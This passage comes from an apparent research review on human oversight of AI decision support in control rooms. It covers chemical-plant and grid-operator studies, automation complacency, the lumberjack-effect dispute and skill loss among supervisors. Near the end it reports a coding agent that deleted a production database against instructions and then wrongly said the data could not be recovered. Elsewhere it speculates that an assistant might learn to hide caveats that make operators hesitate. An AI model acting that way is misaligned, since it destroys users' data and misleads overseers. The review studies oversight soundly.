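*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether better support helps people handle emergencies in a simulated chemical plant. The 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were divided into four groups. The first had paper procedures and a list of alarms that all looked equally urgent. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same support as the third, plus an AI that suggested what to do.

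After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, participants handled three failures, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to regulate a pump while a backup slowly started. The third began when a temperature controller failed. The obvious remedy did not work, so participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made repairs.

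The AI combined a model of causes and effects in the plant with a program that had learned exact control settings by trial and error. It showed the likely cause of a failure, sometimes before an alarm sounded, along with a shortened procedure that included the recommended setting.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compare the two groups that had on-screen procedures, one with the AI and one without it. They report 47 participants, but their group sizes, 23 without the AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. They measured actions in the simulator, eye movements, pulse and skin conductance, and assessed workload and situation awareness with questionnaires and spoken questions.

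| Measure | Result with the AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Time to the first action, the last action and recovery | Shorter |
| Agreement with the settings in the written procedure | Closer |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant and severity of consequences | Nearly the same |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower in the group comparison, but higher according to the conclusion |

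The size of these differences is hard to judge because Abbas and colleagues describe them mainly as higher or lower on a chart of scaled averages. They also contradict themselves about overall performance, saying in the group comparison that it was higher without the AI and in the discussion that it was higher with it. The most dependable result is probably that people with the AI acted sooner. Outcomes for the plant were similar, which suggests that acting sooner did not make much difference to safety in these scenarios.

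Lower situation awareness seems the more likely of the two conflicting results. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the same simulated plant, reports better performance and lower workload but warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), gives a similar warning, though its abstract lists increased awareness as a benefit. Awareness was also measured unevenly. In one test by Amazu and colleagues, the standard questions were about why an alarm had sounded, while the questions for AI users were about what the suggestion concerned and whether it was clear. A person could answer the questions for AI users well by understanding the advice without understanding the plant.

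Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues (2012) asked 32 graduate students to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. A support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the study did not assess situation awareness.

The formaldehyde experiments did not test whether people could correct a faulty AI. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal and used each participant's distance from them as a measure of performance. Participants who stayed closer to the settings recovered the plant faster, as expected when the advice is good. But on this measure, someone who followed every suggestion without thinking would have scored better than someone who rightly refused a bad setting.

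*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations that better support the claim that design matters. Participants without coloured alarms reacted more slowly, and some followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical. One participant triggered an emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Designers can fix problems like these without relying on operators to be more careful.

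Even with good design, several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while using them. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively.

Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and some stopped using the AI when its suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures. Amazu and colleagues attribute these apparent conflicts to confusion between two sources with overlapping information, so the participants' reaction may not show the scepticism needed to catch a wrong proposal. If the advice was sound, they were rejecting good help. Others turned to the AI only when they lacked time to follow the procedures, which is also when they would have had least time to check its advice.

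Abbas and colleagues also propose using AI to predict when an operator is about to fail. Their model did so with 95.8% accuracy in the third scenario, using data from the plant and the participants' actions. The system could then automate the recovery if the operator approved. Accuracy alone does not show how many of the warnings would be false. The operator's approval would also be a weak check on the AI, because the system would request it just after predicting that the operator was about to fail.

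### GridOptions at TenneT

Evidence from professional operators comes from the grid company TenneT, whose GridOptions tool recommends switching actions to prevent overloads forecast for the next 24 hours. The tool shows several options, with evidence for and against each. Operators make all the decisions and arrange the switching themselves. This closely follows the design view, because an operator who compares options has more reason to examine them than one who can only accept or reject a single proposal.

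Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight of the senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four operators completed all of them without help. Two asked questions only about the last tasks, which involved substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. The operators' trust in AI tools, measured by questionnaire, averaged 69.2.

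Three of the eight then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks. They rated its usability 91.7 out of 100 and their workload 0.0. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent first-round results, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the scores, so the usability score is less representative of the whole group. A workload of zero is welcome in routine planning, but it also shows that these sessions were very different from a ten-minute emergency.

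The operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers had expected, except that they sometimes skipped the last steps of opening a substation drawing and viewing the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves an experienced operator time when the tool is correct. But if the tool had changed one breaker in a familiar sequence, an operator who skipped the drawing might have missed the last chance to notice the change.

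Viebahn and colleagues say that the test did not include situations in which the AI would give a less ideal solution, and they suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with them. They also note that participants made too few missteps to show how well they recover from them, and that stress or a high workload might change the results. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but it provides no evidence about whether they can correct it.

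A later design study addressed another limitation, that information in GridOptions flows only from the AI to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, had operators think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room. Forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but operators have less time to act on them. Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different way of working for each of three timeframes:

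- **The day before**, the operator and the AI compare forecasts and explore plans without committing to one.
- **During the day**, they build a set of plans in stages, and the system alerts the operator when conditions exceed a plan's limits.
- **In real time**, the operator narrows the problem and the AI quickly searches for a remedy.

In their real-time example, an unexpected outage overloads the grid. The operator tells the AI which region to consider and gives it less than five minutes to search. The AI presents the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan. This resembles what Herrmann calls a level 3 intervention, because the operator changes the conditions of the calculation instead of waiting to reject its result.

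This would help in the grid example because the operator would already be thinking about the problem when the proposal arrived. But a search of nearly five minutes would use almost half the available time. Unless the operator knew to exclude line C, the search would also start from the same stale record. Koster and colleagues built a prototype interface for these ways of working but report no tests of it with operators.

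### What remains unproved

Operators have an easier task when the advice is correct. We can't tell from the plant experiments or the GridOptions evaluation how many wrong proposals operators would reject, how many good ones they would also reject, or whether they would find a safe alternative in time. A design that helps operators accept good advice faster might also lead them to accept bad advice faster.

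Gaube and colleagues have not shown that their framework reduces harm either. They applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, using a template for documenting oversight. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this gap is useful, but it does not show that people catch more errors once an organisation closes it.

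The design view may also be impossible to disprove, because after any missed error a supporter can point to a clearer display or a longer training course that might have prevented it. To make the claim testable, a company would have to state beforehand which design it considers adequate and how many errors it expects operators to stop.

The existing tests were also short. The plant participants spent about an hour on the scenarios, and every scenario included a failure, whereas the operator of a reliable assistant might go months without seeing a serious error. Gaube and colleagues themselves list fading vigilance and lost expertise among the unsolved challenges. Herrmann proposes that people monitor only on specific occasions or at specific times. That would spare operators much tedious watching, but someone has to know when to look, and an assistant whose data list line C as in service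 would not alert them.

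## The view that people supervise reliable automation badly

Some human-factors researchers doubt that better screens and training can fully solve the problem, because they think it comes from the job of supervising itself. As a machine takes over more of the work and does it more reliably, the person watching it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. This leaves the person least prepared for the hardest part of the job, which is taking over when the machine fails.

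### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this view in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. She starts with designers who regard people as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. They leave the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which may have little to do with one another and which the designers may have given little thought to supporting. Usually the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

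Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot the target and correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy adjustment caused an odd reading. Something is usually wrong with the process when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill then than in normal operation.

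Knowledge of how the process behaves fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argues that people acquire it by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Trials of AI assistants may have the same weakness. If the operators in a trial learned the job without an assistant, their success is weak evidence of how well operators who learn it with one will perform.

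The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the invented case, a grid operator who took over from the AI assistant would have ten minutes to both understand the state of the grid and deal with the emergency.

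Bainbridge cites laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge thought the job was sometimes feasible. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. If shutting down was simple and cheap, the plant could do it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build the process if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her "final irony" is that the most successful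 automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. A company that cuts simulator time to fund its AI assistant would be doing the opposite of what she recommends.

The paper draws on earlier studies and on cases Bainbridge knew, and reports no new experiment. In one case, managers had to be present at a plant at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge uses this case to show how much workers value their skill. It also suggests that some operators will keep in practice if they get the chance, even against their employer's wishes.

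### The 1993 complacency experiment

A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people miss the failures of automation they have come to rely on. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

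The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance.

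The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor. So this result doesn't prove that more reliable automation makes for worse monitoring, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Participants seem to have settled into a fixed way of dividing their attention when reliability was steady, while changing reliability gave them a reason to keep looking. Operators might therefore be more alert with an AI assistant that got noticeably worse during storms than with one that failed at the same low rate all year.

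The effect also depended on participants having other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. This qualifies Bainbridge's point about attention, although the sessions lasted only half an hour and probably contained far more malfunctions than occur in a control room in that time. Real operators rarely have just one task. A grid operator answers the telephone, coordinates maintenance crews and plans for the evening peak, so the condition with several tasks is closer to real work. An employer could remove the other tasks, but the operator would then spend an eight-hour shift watching a system that almost never fails, and Bainbridge thought it impossible to stay attentive in that situation.

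### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Some of the difficulty would remain even if operators' attention never lapsed, because as errors become rarer, a larger share of operators' doubts are groundless. Suppose an operator doubts about 80% of the assistant's wrong proposals and about 5% of its correct ones. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 1,000 proposals produce 80 justified doubts and 45 groundless ones, so it makes sense to investigate every doubt. If the developer improves the assistant until only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, 1,000 proposals produce, on average, 0.8 justified doubts and about 50 groundless ones.

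The operator's judgement is as good as before, but more than 98% of their doubts are now groundless. If each investigation takes five minutes and delays a good remedy, colleagues and managers will soon notice the delays. An operator who stopped investigating would be right nearly every time but would approve the one wrong proposal. Telling operators to be more suspicious doesn't help much, because it also raises the number of groundless doubts. A faster check would help more. If the operator could compare a proposal with the current outage list in five seconds, investigating 50 groundless doubts would take about four minutes.

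Automation can also hide faults. Bainbridge describes controllers that compensate for a developing problem, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. For example, a controller might keep a tank at the right level by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour to make up for a leak. The level on the screen stays normal until the valve is fully open and the tank begins to empty, so the operator may not notice the leak until then. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI assistant does not fail obviously if it writes its proposals in the same confident prose whether its data are fresh or stale.

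An operator's record with an early, error-prone version of an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they will catch in a later one.

### The lumberjack claim

Christopher Wickens and other human-factors researchers turned these concerns into a testable prediction. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but it should also make performance suffer more when the automation fails, because operators have lost situation awareness.

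Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate this with a system that helps surgeons keep track of where they are in a patient's body. As long as the system is right, a more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload. If it makes an error, its users should do worse than surgeons whose less automated system has failed.

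The main support for this view is a 2014 meta-analysis, a combined analysis of earlier studies, by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. It covered 18 studies that varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task. Each study also measured either performance after an unexpected automation failure or situation awareness beforehand. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after failures and less situation awareness.

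An engineer can learn from this result that operators tend to do worse after more advanced automation fails, but not whether they miss 5% more errors or 50% more. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation in each study and ranked the outcomes, counting two outcomes as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (perfectly opposed) to 1 (perfect agreement). This scale shows the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. Also, some of the 18 studies may not have measured what happened after a failure, because a study could qualify by measuring situation awareness alone.

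A slide presentation hosted by NASA proposes transparency as a remedy that can reduce the extra problems while keeping the benefits. The transparency experiments with nuclear crews, described earlier, give some reason to doubt this for automation that carries out whole procedures.

### The dispute over trained crews

Most participants in the studies behind the lumberjack claim were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone else. They list the results of those four and add early results from their own nuclear simulator experiment. The table gives the effect of more automation in each.

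| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Performance after the automation failed | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing simulated drones, outside their own expertise | Worse | No entry | No clear effect |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic laboratory task | No clear effect | No entry | No clear effect |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
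| Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator | Better | No entry | No entry |
| Licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator | No clear effect | No entry | Better |

Jamieson and Skraaning fairly conclude from the table that there is little evidence for the lumberjack claim in complex work. More importantly, only the air traffic study has an entry in the third column, for performance after a failure, so these experiments can neither confirm nor refute the half of the claim that worries safety engineers. Even that study is open to interpretation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, describe it as finding that the automation did improve controllers' performance, but only when it identified every conflict between aircraft.

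The nuclear experiment was the most realistic attempt to fill the gap. Jamieson and Skraaning published the full results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a full-scope simulator, licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, with help from a computerized procedure system. They worked manually and with three higher degrees of automation. At one point a valve failed to close, and the researchers compared how the crews dealt with it.

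More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or have the expected effect on workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, though under the lumberjack claim it should have fallen. Jamieson and Skraaning describe this as a large effect in their 2018 paper, and they advise designers to be cautious about applying the claim to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the realism but raised five objections.

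- **What failed.** The valve broke while the procedure system went on working. To test the claim, the procedure system would have had to break down or make a mistake, for instance by suggesting a wrong step.
- **Routine work.** The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether automation brings a benefit in normal conditions and a cost in failures.
- **The number of crews.** Eight crews worked in each condition, which may be too few to reveal a real difference.
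- **Situation awareness.** The questionnaire tested whether operators knew which plant measurements were important, rather than what those measurements were at the time. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- **The crews' own opinions.** Asked about being "out of the loop", the crews gave less favourable ratings as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance did not change.

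The objection that the equipment failed, rather than the automation, seems decisive for AI assistants. A working procedure system can help a crew deal with a broken valve, but when an assistant proposes a wrong step, the assistant has created the problem. Wickens and colleagues say it is plausible that more automation would improve fault management when equipment breaks and the automation works, and the experiment is useful evidence that it at least does no obvious harm in that situation. The experiment is not evidence that crews would catch a wrong step from the assistant.

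The two sides' labels may also have added to the confusion. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table, which appears to draw on the same experiment, lists the crews' task performance as routine and leaves the column for automation failures empty. By 2019 they were treating the stuck valve as the failure condition. Either label is defensible, because the plant had failed and the automation had not, but the lumberjack claim is about cases in which the automation itself fails.

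The small number of crews makes it hard to conclude that there is no effect. Suppose that high automation triples the share of failures that crews mishandle, from one in ten when working manually to three in ten. Eight crews would then mishandle, on average, about one failure in the manual condition and two or three with high automation. Chance could easily produce that difference or hide it. Each crew also worked in every condition, so after one stuck valve it had reason to expect another.

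In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each objection, say that the critique misrepresented them on one point, and keep their sceptical conclusion. They see no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. That may be true, but a sample of eight crews is too small to distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. Their better argument is that people who want to use results from students to guide the design of nuclear control rooms bear the burden of showing that the results carry over, which they have not yet done.

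Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "more automation" is a single thing that can have an effect. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which several airlines began with rigid levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off in many combinations. AI assistants can also be automated in different respects. One might search thousands of remedies but be unable to operate a breaker, while another opens breakers by a simple fixed rule. Each is highly automated in one respect, and an operator could fail to supervise them for different reasons.

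### Rail signallers and student reactor operators

Two other simulator studies looked at how supervising feels and what supervisors do. Balfe and colleagues tested six signallers, who set routes for trains through junctions and stations. All six had at least five years' experience at the same large signal box in London. They worked at three levels of automation, all in use on British railways. At the lowest level, they set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. At the highest level, Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains.

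Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored the run against the timetable.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed paths | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
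| Average workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Average score for the whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | About 20 seconds | About 4 minutes | About 6 minutes |

High automation gave the best average score, the most consistent scores and the lowest workload, even during the disruption. But workload also rose most at this level when the platform closed, by nearly two points compared with about one at the other levels. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this rise may reflect the effort of returning to the task and rebuilding an adequate picture of it. That fits Bainbridge's account, though the signallers in this study managed the return and still reported less work than signalling by hand would have involved.

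The study cannot show whether automation made the disruption itself harder to handle, because the simulator produced one score for the whole half hour. Good performance in the first fifteen minutes could have hidden poor performance in the rest. The study had only six participants, and Balfe and colleagues describe its statistical power as weak.

After the closure, the signallers placed electronic reminders on parts of the track, which prevent Automatic Route Setting from sending trains there. Reminders are meant mainly as safety devices, but signallers commonly use them to control the automation. The signallers seemed to know that the system cannot be relied on to choose well during disruption, and in effect they corrected it before it could make a mistake. This is good evidence that experts can intervene when they know the automation's weak point and someone tells them that conditions have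 changed. In the grid example, nobody tells the operator that the assistant is relying on an old record.

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* is a 2025 study of the approval and veto arrangements described earlier. Students with no operating experience supervised an automated emergency procedure in a nuclear plant simulator. Under "management by consent", the automation waited for the student's approval. Under "management by exception", it went ahead by itself unless particular circumstances required the student's involvement.

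Overall workload did not differ reliably between the two modes, but students felt more rushed under management by exception. They rated time pressure at 28 out of 100 in that mode, against 19 when the automation waited for their approval. This makes sense, because automation that needs no approval sets the pace. Yet they also responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task under management by exception. They may have had attention to spare, or they may have diverted it from the procedure.

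Those explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the study's results do not show which is right. The results cover workload, trust, physiological signals and the secondary task, but not how often students caught the automation's mistakes. Because the students were novices, the results also do not show whether licensed crews would feel the same pressure.

### AI agents and the loss of skill

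The lumberjack experiments track attention and awareness over minutes or hours, so they can't test Bainbridge's other concern, that skills decay over years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's concern about skills to AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out many steps with little human direction.

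On this view, users have to pursue a goal and supervise an agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly prompts them for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the searching, comparing and doubting that would keep their judgement sharp. Beginners may never acquire the expertise they need to supervise the agent.

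The evidence for this is uneven. In the most relevant research Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows how supervision becomes less thorough, but not that the developers had become less able to check code when they tried. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from control-room work. The evidence that people lose operating skill by supervising AI agents still comes mostly from older research on automation and from users' own reports. Such a loss is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how fast it happens.

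Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's controllers did not pose. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful supervision even harder. Suppose a grid company retrained its assistant on the proposals that operators had accepted, and operators tended to hesitate when a proposal said "assumes that line C is in service". The assistant might learn to leave out that statement, the most useful one on the screen, without anyone having decided to remove it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not report observing one.

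People who hold this view recommend regular work without the AI, breaks, moving people between tasks, and having supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. The first is Bainbridge's advice about manual control. *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's site, makes a similar recommendation and compares it to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot.

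Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because if the company tells operators that it plants errors and reveals each one afterwards, they can learn that the mistake came from a test rather than from the assistant. Planting errors secretly would be more likely to cause the distrust Bainbridge feared.

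Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people might not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they unfold. The second is that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first reason is convincing for fast work with many steps. The second is a forecast, and it might be wrong in industries that change their control-room software slowly and retrain everyone when they do.

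### When the AI is better at the task than its supervisor

Supervision also changes when the AI outperforms the person. *The oversight paradox* uses GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, to show how quickly this can happen. Human experts answer about 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test appeared in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. Answering exam questions is different from making switching decisions, but it would be unwise to design a control room on the assumption that operators will always outperform the assistant.

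Bainbridge had already called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. Companies install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person can, and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot repeat those decisions in real time to check them. Bainbridge also asked whose answer the operator should accept when the two differ, if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision in the first place.

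Suppose an AI assistant is right 99% of the time, an operator working alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, the assistant will be right and the operator wrong about 99 times, while the operator will be right and the assistant wrong only about nine times. An operator who insisted on their own answer at every disagreement would therefore introduce eleven mistakes for each one they corrected. An operator who always deferred to the assistant would avoid introducing mistakes but would also correct none.

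Operators can avoid this problem by contributing something other than a second opinion. In the grid example, even if the operator is much slower than the assistant at finding a switching remedy, they may still know from a conversation that morning that line C is out. That knowledge justifies rejecting the proposal however good the assistant's record is. Operators can also check results that are easier to verify than to produce. Finding the best of several thousand switching plans is hard, but running one plan through an independent simulation with current outage data may take a minute. Bainbridge likewise expected operators to judge only at a higher level whether the computer's decisions were acceptable.

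This kind of supervision can reduce performance. Bainbridge noted that if operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if these are not the most efficient. A grid company might have to choose a slightly worse remedy because an operator can verify it in time. Where the loss of performance is too great, or no independent information exists, a better-performing AI leaves the operator with formal authority but no good basis for using it.

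*The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the supervisor could still do the job without the AI. That is the right test for handover, when the assistant stops and someone has to run the grid, but it is less useful for judging whether a supervisor can catch errors. An operator who could do the whole job unaided might still miss the outage of line C if no screen showed it, while a less skilled colleague with the maintenance log open could catch it. A company needs both abilities in its control room and should seek separate evidence of each.

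### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The dispute has lasted partly because each side has tested a different situation. A fair experiment would put licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, give them their usual other duties, and vary how much the assistant does, from giving advice to acting unless the crew vetoes it. It would measure routine performance and pause the simulation to ask the crews about the current state of the plant rather than which measurements are important.

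Some crews would face a broken valve while the assistant worked correctly, as in Jamieson and Skraaning's study. Others would face a wrong step from the assistant, which they could detect using information elsewhere in the control room. The error should come after the assistant has worked faultlessly for hours, and only each crew's first error should count, because a crew that has seen one will look for the next. Before the trial, both sides would have to agree on what counts as a failure and how large a difference would matter.

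The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Suppose the lumberjack claim is right and the share of crews that catch the error falls from 80% with low automation to 50% with high automation. With one error per crew, researchers would need about 40 crews in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is five times as many per condition as in the nuclear study. Researchers could probably recruit that many only by adding the test to refresher training at several companies. Signallers already do refresher training on the rail simulator that Balfe and colleagues used.

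Measuring skill loss would require a longer study. A company could test how well its crews work without the assistant before introducing it, test them again after one and two years, and compare them with crews at a similar site that had not yet adopted it. It could also test whether an hour of manual work each week prevents any decline. New recruits would be the most informative group, since they have no earlier skills to rely on.

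If crews did better at routine work but caught fewer of the assistant's errors as automation increased, Wickens and colleagues would be right about trained operators as well as students. If the catch rate stayed level across that many crews, designers could focus on causes other than the degree of automation. Perhaps the most likely result is that more automation helps crews deal with a broken plant but makes them worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes. The existing experiments don't contradict this. If it is true, a company could not judge how well its crews notice the assistant's mistakes from how well they deal with a broken plant.

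## The view that some limits must be set before the AI acts

Some of an AI assistant's actions leave a crew no time to correct an error, even if they notice it. Because of such actions, people who hold a third view want the company to decide beforehand what the AI may not do, and to build that limit into the equipment or software so that safety does not depend on a person stepping in.

The simplest reason to set limits in advance is that the AI may act before the operator can intervene, as with the assistant that opens the breaker within a second of the alarm and reports afterwards. There can also be too many decisions to check, even when the operator has time to intervene in any one of them. If the AI makes thirty proposals an hour and each takes four minutes to check, an hour's proposals take two hours to check, so the operator has to skip half of them or spend half as long on each.

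Some actions are also difficult or impossible to reverse. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, which would have been true if no other copy had existed. Instructions work only if the AI follows them, but the deletion would have failed if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the database.

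### When real-time control works and where it fails

Manheim and Homewood argue that a person who supervises an AI as it runs must understand the system and its outputs, and must be able to intervene before an automated decision does harm. Whether the person has time to intervene depends on how fast the system acts, how fast harm follows and how quickly the person can notice and react. They also list practical needs, including training, a suitable interface, the right incentives and a way to recognize a loss of control.

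Their examples of fuel injection and AI-written code described earlier each break one condition. Supervision fails differently when the person is there only to approve. Even if the company has written down when that person should refuse, the result is only "a veneer of human oversight" unless the system can accept a refusal and act on it. A grid operator would be in this position if the screen kept returning the same proposal until someone approved it, or if managers allowed only 20 seconds for each approval.

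In this account, control always requires either limits defined in advance or a person's immediate judgement. When judgement would come too late, control depends on the limits alone. Manheim and Homewood still expect people to be needed alongside limits. Aircraft guidance systems are restricted to set altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, infusion pumps to dose ranges, and industrial robots to safety cages. People still monitor all three, and miscommunication or alert fatigue can lead to failures despite the limits.

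### Amazon's criticism of human approval

Amazon makes the argument about volume as a seller. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post from its cloud-computing business, AWS, summarizes the company's reply to a January 2026 request from the US standards agency NIST for advice on securing AI agents. AWS warns that if people must approve every action, the number of decisions may overwhelm them. Approval then becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and liability shifts to people "placed in a position to fail".

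AWS therefore wants companies to start with fixed controls outside the AI model that determine which tools, operations and data an agent can use, whatever the model produces. It would require human approval for high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable production data. Companies could relax approval for a particular type of task as they collect records of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. AWS expects some limits to stay in place however good those records are, because certain actions would have unacceptable consequences.

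The post gives no figures on how quickly reviewers stop deliberating, and AWS sells the kind of controls the post recommends. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail business also moved towards more human review in March 2026, after four high-severity incidents in one week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

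That incident closely resembles the grid example, with the wiki in place of the outage record. The engineer already stood between the agent and the website but acted on the agent's mistaken advice, so tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped. A limit on the website itself might have helped, such as a system that releases every change, whoever made it, to a small share of customers first.

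### The nuclear rule for choosing between operator and automatic action

Nuclear regulators had to choose between people and automatic equipment long before anyone proposed AI assistants. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, explains how a company can justify leaving a slower fault to its operators:

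1. Start the clock when the control room receives an indication that the plant needs a safety system.
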